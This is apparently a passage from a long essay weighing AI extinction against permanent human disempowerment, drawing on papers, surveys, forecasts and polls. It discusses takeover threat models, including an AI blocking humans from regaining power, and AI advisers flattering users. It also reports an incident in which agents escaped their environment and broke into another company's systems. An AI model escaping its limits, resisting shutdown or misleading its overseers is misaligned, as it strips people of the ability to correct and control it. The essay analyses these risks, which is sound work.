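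The distinction between income and power matters for policy too. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles points out that a universal basic income would give people money but no influence. The post suggests keeping people in certain jobs, for example in politics and infrastructure, to preserve human control of society. A reader replied that new technology has always created new kinds of work, such as programming. New kinds of work would help only if people could do them better or more cheaply than AI.

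### Ownership, votes and honest advisers

People who lost their wages could still own shares, land and the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises this as its main economic objection. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners, who are human. If they earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any pay above that. A few people would then own almost everything, but humans as a whole would not have lost power.

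The objection holds unless something makes the wealth under AI control grow faster than the wealth that serves people. If both grew at the same rate, people would keep the same share forever. But suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and AI systems control the other 1%. If people's wealth grows by 20% a year and the AI systems' wealth by 30%, the AI share reaches half after about 57 years. By then people are more than 30,000 times as rich as at the start, so they might not feel that anything has gone wrong. But the amount of land on Earth hasn't grown, and they can outbid the AI systems for only about half of it.

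Owning property has not always been enough to keep power. The writer Beren Millidge, cited in *Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In a comment on an online copy of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett draws a different lesson. Few people now regret the aristocracy's decline, and he suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could also be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats kept their legal rights and their descendants could find work in the new economy, while people whom nobody needed as workers would have only their legal rights.

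*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by saying that humans will still vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI systems might do less economic harm than taxing people, because AI systems may not want leisure and so may have no reason to work less. This is a good answer for the early stages, but a government that could ignore strikes and mutinies might not obey an election either. Voters who want to limit AI's role would therefore do better to act while the state still depends on them.

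The best objection is that people would see the loss of control coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would have extremely capable AI advisers. If those advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders before they lost power, and a few dozen people with so much at stake should be able to agree on a way out. A slow decline would also give everyone time to study the problem and fix it with AI's help. The notes conclude that all humans losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as a few humans taking all of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

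The same notes describe how honest advice might fail. In their scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, many of whom prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People who insist on honest AI use it more cautiously, so they fall behind. Those who get ahead adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the belief that an AI has as much right as anyone to pursue its own projects. Citizens' advisers might also be less capable than those of a large company with far more computing power.

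This failure is plausible, since accurate warnings about fossil fuels did not stop emissions from rising for decades. But political leaders could expect to keep their positions while the climate warmed, whereas here they would be giving up their own power. So the objection is a reason to think it less likely that every human loses influence, but it is much less reassuring for everyone outside the small group of leaders and owners.

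*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, also predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with AI alone. If so, the first people to lose out would lose to other people working with AI.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive and assume that every reaction to AI makes the decline worse. Real societies fight over new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organizing than the machine-breakers were.

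Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's ruling party controls how companies there use it. He expects conflict within and between countries. Fear of very advanced AI could change society before such AI exists, a change he calls a *social singularity*. People who believed they were about to lose control might stop or redirect the technology, and so prevent the loss they had predicted.

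His criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but a weaker reason to think that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and later workers won concessions largely because employers and governments needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI would remove that need, and that AI surveillance could stop a revolt before it began. Countries that held back on AI might also become weaker than those that did not.

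Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on. Jedlička accepts that humanity might not be as lucky with AI as with earlier technologies, and that control could still be lost for good. He also imagines a sudden revolution interrupting a long decline. People would then have been losing power for years, as in the gradual scenario, but the loss would not be permanent.

### How lost does control have to be?

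*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts losses of control into three degrees.

| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe possible, such as human extinction | No, it is permanent |

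To define these categories, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction. They separate a deviation from a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from a United States government assessment of national risks.

The scale works well for accidents and attacks, but it is unclear where permanent disempowerment would fall on it. Stix and colleagues leave that outcome out because it is too uncertain for their method. They use economic damage to measure both how severe a loss is and how long it lasts. If people lost all influence while the economy boomed, there might be no economic damage to measure.

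Their idea of persistence also differs from permanence. Persistence refers to how hard it is to stop the AI and the harm already under way, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes from falling. It doesn't include how hard it is to reverse the harm already done, and disempowerment is permanent only if nobody can ever reverse it.

In defining permanent disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki separate the influence people have now from their chance of keeping or regaining it. A prisoner who will be released in a year may be no freer today than one who will never be released. Similarly, a survey of how many decisions AI makes could show how much influence people had lost, but not whether they could regain it.

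*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing decisions to a wise and well-meaning AI might be a great improvement. It may be, and people who could reverse the arrangement would not be permanently disempowered. If they could not reverse it, they would be relying on the AI to remain wise and well-meaning forever.

### What people would need to regain control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things. People must be able to choose and change their goals. They need a working cycle of observing the world, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever obstacles arise. Finally, the people, institutions and machines they rely on must work toward roughly the same goals.

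People often regain control once they fix whatever failed, but losses can also add up until recovery is impossible. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. A society that hands its factories, army and courts to AI one at a time might similarly be able to recover from the early handovers, and find out only afterwards which one made the loss of control permanent.

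The paper also observes that control always means control by someone, and that humanity can lose it without AI gaining it. If AI systems disrupted governments and markets so badly that nobody could achieve anything, nobody would be in charge. That might be easier to recover from than a takeover, because there would be no ruler to defeat.

The next table gives rough judgments, based on the four requirements, of whether people could recover from three kinds of loss.

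| What people need | After an AI takeover | After a gradual decline | Under a human dictator whom AI keeps in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The will to take control back | Most would want to | Many might be content, or too dependent to risk it | Many would want to |
| A clear view of what has happened | Likely, unless the AI hides it | Doubtful, since elections and markets may look normal | Likely, despite propaganda |
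| Enough capacity to act | Very little, if AI controls all force | Some at first, then less as skills and wealth are lost | Very little, if machines have replaced soldiers |
| Institutions and machines that will cooperate | None, unless AI systems disagree | Some laws, countries and AI systems may still help | Few, unless officials or AI systems change sides |

After a takeover, recovery would be hardest if the AI could maintain itself and had no rivals. It would understand that people might try to regain power, and it could act to stop them, for example by never letting them build another advanced AI. The takeover would be less secure if several AI systems shared power and came into conflict, or if their machines still needed human engineers.

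A gradual decline may involve no such opponent. People could recover by changing laws, breaking up companies or switching systems off, if enough of them agreed. But they would depend on the systems they wanted to switch off. If AI ran the farms, hospitals and power stations and nobody remembered how to run them, taking control back might kill millions. The loss would become harder to reverse with every skill that people forgot, and AI systems might begin to resist attempts to change this because their instructions were to keep everything running.

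The dictatorship is hard to classify because one human still has influence. For everyone else, the loss of control could be as complete as in an AI takeover. Past dictators had to trust generals and guards, and every past dictator eventually died. AI could remove the need for that trust, and a dictator could order it to keep enforcing his rules after his death. No living person would then have any say, so humanity would be disempowered even though the AI had never disobeyed anyone. But a dictator can change his mind, choose a kinder successor or give an order that weakens his system. A dictator who understood the world only through AI advice might have less control than he thought.

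### Why permanence needs its own argument

A low yearly chance of recovery is not enough to make a loss of control permanent. If people had a constant 0.1% chance each year of regaining control, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and would almost certainly do so within 10,000. The loss would still be terrible, because many generations would live and die without power.

For the loss to be permanent, the chance of recovery has to shrink fast enough. Suppose that it starts at a rate r of 2% a year and that this rate itself falls by a fraction d each year. The probability that people never recover is then roughly

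P(never) = e^(−r/d)

| Yearly fall in the rate of recovery | Chance that people never recover |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 2% | 37% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 90% |

The mathematics is the same as for an AI searching for refuges with machines that wear out, except that here people run out of opportunities. The model leaves out sudden changes, such as a war between AI systems that gave people a new opportunity after centuries. It also assumes that people survive, since the outcome would be extinction if they died out before they regained control.

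Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain what would make recovery less and less likely, and why nothing would reverse that trend. Better surveillance, lost skills and self-maintaining machines are possible explanations, but none of them follows just from AI taking over most work or most decisions.

Even people living in such a world could not easily tell whether their loss of control was permanent. If they had a 2% chance of regaining control each year, there would still be a 36% chance that they had not regained it after 50 years. Fifty years without a successful revolt would therefore be only weak evidence that no revolt could ever succeed.

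A prediction of extinction needs no separate argument for permanence, because nobody would be left to recover.

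## Whether the case for AI risk should rest on extinction or on lost control

The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on AI systems being able to take control away from people permanently, and on that being a disaster even if nobody died. But many of the best-known warnings are about extinction, so someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone may see no reason to worry about losing control.

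### Six premises and no deaths

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans.

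| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
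| This grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered practically everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So the whole calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. These numbers are very soft. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

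None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions deaths. He lists mass destruction, and even extinction, among the ways an AI might disempower people, but the same list includes hacking, persuasion and selling useful services. He also points out that developers might train a system not to harm people directly and still fail to stop it from seeking power. People could then lose control of the world to systems that had never physically hurt anyone.

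The fifth premise is a large step, from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and the world has absorbed larger losses. Carlsmith thinks people might well contain the first serious failures and respond with recalls, laws and treaties, so he gives this step only a 40% probability. The claim that disempowerment would be permanent also needs its own argument.

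### What extinction adds to the argument

Carlsmith's fifth premise leads to extinction only with a further premise, that the AI systems in power kill everyone or let everyone die. If the probability of that step is 25%, as Greenblatt estimates, the 5.4% falls to about 1.4%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it close to 100%, which would leave the 5.4% almost unchanged. Whatever the probability, extinction by this route can't be more likely than the loss of control that leads to it.

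Lost control is at least as likely as extinction from an AI takeover only if "lost control" includes takeovers that kill everyone as well as those that leave survivors. Permanent disempowerment applies only to survivors, so it could be less likely than extinction. If an AI takeover had a 90% chance of killing everyone and survivors never recovered, extinction would be nine times as likely as permanent disempowerment. AI could also lead to extinction without taking control, for example if a terrorist group used it to design a disease. Those risks have to be counted separately.

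Resting the case on extinction does make another step easier, because hardly anyone needs persuading that the death of every person would be terrible. Carlsmith's sixth premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is open to dispute. He gives it 95% but admits he hasn't thought about it much. Someone might expect very intelligent systems to discover what is right and act on it, or might think that AI rulers with rich and happy lives would make a good future. Carlsmith rejects the first idea, arguing that a machine built to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and would not conclude that it ought to win.

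His premise is about disempowerment that nobody chose. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI. Sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly.

How much this matters depends on the numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems take control for good, and a 25% chance that everyone dies if they do. Let x be the chance that AI rule over survivors would be an existential catastrophe, and assume that extinction always would be. The total risk of existential catastrophe is then

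0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75x)

| Chance that AI rule over survivors is a catastrophe (x) | Total risk | Part due to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 5% |
| 0% | 5% | 5% |

Talking only about extinction leaves out about three quarters of the risk for someone who shares Carlsmith's 95% confidence that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but very little for someone who thinks life under AI rule would probably be fine. The choice between the two framings therefore depends partly on a value judgment, which evidence about bunkers or pathogens can't settle.

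### Christiano's 22%, 11% and 46%

People often asked Paul Christiano for his probability of a really bad outcome from AI. In 2023 he gave several probabilities instead of one, because he thought the question mixed up dying with having a bad future.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| AI systems that other AI systems build take over later | 7% |
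| **Any AI takeover** | **22%** |
| Most people die because of a takeover (part of the 22%) | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **An irreversibly damaged future from any of these causes** | **46%** |

The last figure is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%. The estimates for deaths and a damaged future cover the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete. Christiano thought a takeover would kill most people about half the time, which is still far short of extinction. Even he, while trying to distinguish the two, labelled the 9% for other deaths "extinction" in one line of his list.

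He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another. That imprecision is a good reason to ignore the difference between 22% and 25%, but it doesn't explain the gap between 11% and 46%, which are estimates of different things.

Writers have not always distinguished extinction from outcomes that people could survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano's 46% next to Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% among expert estimates, just after a survey result that it calls "extinction risk". Hinton was talking about extinction, but Christiano's 46% included dystopias with billions of people in them. The paper adds that "doom" means different things to different people, but a reader who sees only the list would think that Christiano was far more worried than Hinton about everyone dying. The list also includes 10–25% for Dario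 Amodei, the head of Anthropic. As quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he gave that figure for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive.

### What AI researchers were asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers does not separate the two outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance that everyone dies, a 5% chance that everyone lives under AI rule, or any mixture of the two.

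The survey does show how much wording matters, because the team randomly assigned people different versions of this question. Everyone also answered a separate question about how human-level AI would turn out in the long run.

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
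| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

The third row should not be higher than the first, because it describes a narrower event. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. Yet the third row's median was twice as high, probably because naming a way for the catastrophe to happen made it easier to imagine. Since changing a few words can move the median this much, it would be a mistake to read much into small differences between surveys.

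The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. According to Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Critics have objected to the survey's wording and its sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's view that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds to the worry that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, 15% of those invited replied, and the median was still 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good defence of the sample but not of the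 wording, since people who have barely considered a topic are probably the most easily influenced by how a question is phrased.

A different team let researchers describe their worries in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that the thousands of answers were mostly about more immediate social harms. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of those invited took part, but the result is believable and compatible with the other survey. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment and still name misinformation first when asked what worries them.

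Survey results can depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, they gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the combined question.

All the researchers' figures above are from 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could hold that view because they worry about extinction, lost control, unemployment or something else.

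### Forecasters who had to be more specific

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid participants for forecasting well and for persuading people who disagreed with them. The participants were specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The institute separated forecasts about AI from those about other causes, and forecasts of mass death from those of extinction. It defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, so the extinction forecasts include some futures in which humanity might recover.

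| By 2100 | AI specialists (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

Both groups thought extinction was at most about a quarter as likely as mass death. This ratio of medians is crude, but it suggests that people who disagreed strongly about AI agreed that killing nearly everyone would be a large extra step.

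Four months of argument hardly brought the two sides closer. EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* describes the debate among the 169 participants and gives the final estimates for extinction by AI as 6% and 1%. Those are actually the tournament's estimates for extinction from any cause. The specialists' estimate for AI was 3%, half the figure given.

To find out why people disagreed, the institute then paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that lasted a million years. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The sceptics were far from sure that AI would turn out well, but they mostly doubted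 that it would destroy humanity so completely and so soon. Debating extinction this century had hidden how much the two groups agreed on.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, returned to measuring risk by deaths. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress was rapid, and a 2% chance if it was slow. A forecast of deaths is much easier to check than a forecast of "doom", but it leaves out every future in which people lose control and stay alive.

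Some of these forecasters' predictions about the speed of AI progress can now be checked. The tournament's specialists expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030, and the superforecasters expected it around 2035. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Epoch AI examined forecasts for 2025 from a group in which three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. It found that the group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research were mostly close to the actual results.

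The people who were more worried have a better record of predicting how fast AI would improve. This record makes the first of Carlsmith's premises more likely than many sceptics thought. It is much weaker evidence about the later premises, and almost no evidence about whether an AI that had taken power would let people live.

### From extinction to control in public statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is a little odd, since either would probably leave many survivors.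 Most signatories presumably meant that AI was among the worst dangers, and had no particular view on whether it would kill everyone or leave a few thousand survivors.

Later statements have said more about control. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, lists concerns about economic obsolescence, disempowerment and loss of control before possible extinction. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. Their statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research, but doesn't mention extinction.

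Extinction returned to the headlines after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The post had more than 110 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and estimated the chance that every human dies at more than 10%. Common Dreams reports that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, and Fortune (2026) reports that he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

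Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." He added only that "most people" *could* die if that happened, whereas Hubinger had written "all humans". Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano on the risk of an "irreversible loss of control", but the headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presents his view as support for a claim about extinction.

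The replies to the warnings were also mostly about extinction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts thought incidents that had already happened justified tighter oversight but not panic. Those incidents were losses of control. In one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development as a result. So the security experts' concerns were closer to Christiano's than the headlines suggested, although he feared a permanent loss of control and they were dealing with temporary ones.

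In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A government can agree to that without taking a view on whether AI could kill everyone.

### Objections that only work against extinction

The main advantage of arguing from lost control is that it avoids several good objections. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in *Levels of Doom*, which distinguishes extinction, disempowerment and *eutopia*, a future in which people keep the resources and freedom to develop as far as they choose. Yudkowsky presents his arguments as arguments for extinction, but Nesov thinks many of them would still hold as arguments for disempowerment if some AI systems cared just enough about humanity to preserve it. Someone who replies that a few people would survive therefore hasn't answered these arguments, unless they also think disempowerment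 would be acceptable.

The objections from earlier sections can be sorted in this way. The entries are rough judgments.

| Objection | Against extinction | Against permanently lost control |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred survivors could restart the species | Strong | No force |
| Bombs and diseases would not reach everyone | Strong | Weak, since a ruler need not reach everyone |
| Sparing people would cost a powerful AI almost nothing | Strong if the AI cares at all | No force |
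| AI would need people to keep its machines running | Strong until robots can do it | Weaker, since people could work for the AI |
| AI systems won't seek power | Strong if true | Strong against a takeover, weak against gradual disempowerment |
| People might regain control later | No force once everyone is dead | Strong if true |

The first four rows contain most of the evidence that humans are hard to wipe out. A person could accept all of it and still have no reason to reject Carlsmith's argument. The last row, by contrast, contains a difficulty for the broader claim that the claim about extinction doesn't face.

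Control can also be lost in small and temporary ways, so people can study such losses before a large or permanent one. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence about how AI agents get past their limits and how quickly their developers notice. It is weak evidence that a permanent loss is coming, because OpenAI regained control of its agents. But extinction has no small or temporary form, and even the closest substitutes, such as a deadly attack that used AI, would provide little evidence about whether the last survivors would die.

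Finally, overstating the risk of extinction can discredit the whole case for AI risk. If people hear for years that AI will kill everyone, and then hear a convincing explanation of why some people on remote islands would survive, they may conclude that the experts were wrong about the danger in general.

### Why people still argue from extinction

"Extinction" is a clearer term than "loss of control", which has no agreed meaning, or "disempowerment", which is hardly better. Nesov observes that some people hear "disempowerment" as a polite word for extinction and others as a description of a pleasant life. Many people feel they have little power over the world today and are content anyway, so they might reasonably ask what would change if their distant rulers were machines.

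Some people would also welcome humans losing control to AI, perhaps because they expect AI systems to govern better than politicians or think that more advanced minds ought to inherit the world. Most of them would still object to being killed. A campaign against extinction can therefore include people who disagree about almost everything else, and Nesov considers that a good reason for some campaigners to warn only about extinction.

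He also warns against switching between the two. Someone who fears extinction may retreat to "existential risk" when challenged, because the broader term is easier to defend, and later go back to talking about everyone dying. A listener who agreed only that people might lose some power is then treated as having agreed that everyone might die. The opposite switch also happens, when an enthusiast for superintelligence talks about abundance and stability but says little about who would be in charge.

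Yudkowsky and Soares have a simpler reason to talk about extinction, which is that they expect it. If they are right that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, a warning about disempowerment would understate the danger. For people who agree with Greenblatt or Christiano, "AI could kill everyone" is true but leaves out most of the futures they worry about.

On balance, the case is stronger when it rests on lost control, if the speaker says which kind. "AI systems could take power from people permanently and without their agreement, and might then kill many or all of them" is longer than "AI could kill us all", but it answers most of the complaints about vagueness and treats extinction as a possibility that needs its own evidence. People who would be content under AI rule will remain unconvinced, and answering them requires arguing about the value of self-government. Telling them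 that they would die, when the speaker thinks this only 25% likely, would avoid that argument.

### How the public responds

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. In it, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would advance beyond human control. This ten-point gap is small compared with the difference in likelihood that Greenblatt or Christiano would see between the two outcomes. But the poll counts how many people think each outcome is likely, so it doesn't show what probability they would give to either.

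Extinction was still a common concern a year later. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults from the week after Coxon's resignation. Of those polled, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

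Questions about control get even broader agreement. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 80% of American adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This doesn't prove that "control" is the more persuasive word, because people were saying what they wanted the government to do, not what they thought would happen, and it is easy to agree that a powerful machine should stay under control.

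An experiment can test the effect of a message better than a comparison of polls can, because it gives different messages to similar groups of people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with about 10,800 participants. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe, but it didn't make them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from today's problems. But the experiments compared catastrophe with present harms, so they can't show whether "extinction" or "lost control" works better as a message.

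A direct test would warn half of a sample about extinction and the other half about a permanent loss of control, then ask everyone about the same policy. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the closest recent poll to such a test, comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation. It found majority support for binding oversight under each framing it tried, and 86% support for a guaranteed off switch. If independent work confirms this, the choice of framing matters less for winning public support than for getting the argument right.

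## How the two framings change priorities

People who fear extinction and people who fear losing control both place a high priority on preventing an AI takeover. They have more reason to disagree about refuges, a gradual decline in human influence, and humans who might use AI to seize power. How much they disagree depends mostly on how bad they think life without control would be.

### What each project would change

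The table gives rough judgments of how much seven kinds of project would help. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

| Project | Value for preventing extinction | Value for preventing permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | High | High |
| Limits on AI development | High if people use the extra time well | High if people use the extra time well |
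| Pandemic defence | High, with or without AI | Moderate, since an AI might use a disease to take power |
| Refuges | Some, in disasters that leave few survivors | Very little |
| Checks on concentrated power | Low, since a dictator would probably keep people alive | High, if rule by one person counts as lost control |
| Keeping institutions dependent on people | Moderate, since a gradual decline could end in extinction | High |
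| Making a takeover less deadly | High | Low, since the survivors would still have no power |

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extinction happens only if intervention, survival and adaptation all fail. Anyone trying to prevent it can therefore work on any of the three, including the survival of the last few people. A gradual loss of control, by contrast, may involve no single incident to stop.

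Some of these projects would be worth their cost even to someone who cares only about people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley outline a ten-year programme for the United States that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new diseases, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

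That reduction would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The 0.1-point figure is their own judgment, though they consider it a low bar. The AI part of the programme costs at most $10 billion, so at the same value per life it would pay for itself with a much smaller reduction in risk, about 1 in 65,000.

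Refuges do badly on this test because they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley therefore suggest funding them according to how much citizens care about future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for this, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

Their main calculation counts only deaths, so it would place no value on preventing a loss of control in which nobody died. A government could fix this by asking citizens what they would pay to keep governing themselves, just as it might ask what they would pay for refuges.

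### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on the value of life without control. Let T be the chance of an AI takeover, E the chance that a takeover leads to extinction, and d the value of a future in which people survive but never regain power. A future under human control is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − T) + T × (1 − E) × d

Suppose that the chance of a takeover (T) is 20% and the chance that a takeover leads to extinction (E) is 25%, which is Greenblatt's estimate. Let d be the value of a future in which humans survive a takeover, on a scale where extinction is 0 and no takeover is 1. Halving T then gains 0.1 × (1 − 0.75d), and halving E gains 0.025d.

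| Value of a disempowered future (d) | Gain from halving the chance of takeover | Gain from halving the chance of extinction given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0325 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.0925 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.1375 | −0.0125 |

If life after humans permanently lose control is nearly as good as life with control, preventing a takeover is only about 1.4 times as valuable as making one less likely to kill everyone. If life without control is worth only a tenth as much, preventing a takeover is 37 times as valuable. In that case, a project that made takeovers less deadly would be the better choice only if it cost less than 1/37 as much as a project that prevented them.

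Halving the chance of takeover gains more in every row because it also prevents the extinctions that takeovers would cause. The two gains are equal only if d is 1, meaning that people lose nothing by losing control. So the choice of framing hardly affects whether to work on preventing takeovers, but it greatly affects how much to spend on everything else.

The model leaves out gradual disempowerment and human dictators, and it treats every future under human control as equally good. William MacAskill's argument, below, is largely an objection to that last assumption.

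### When the death toll should change people's plans

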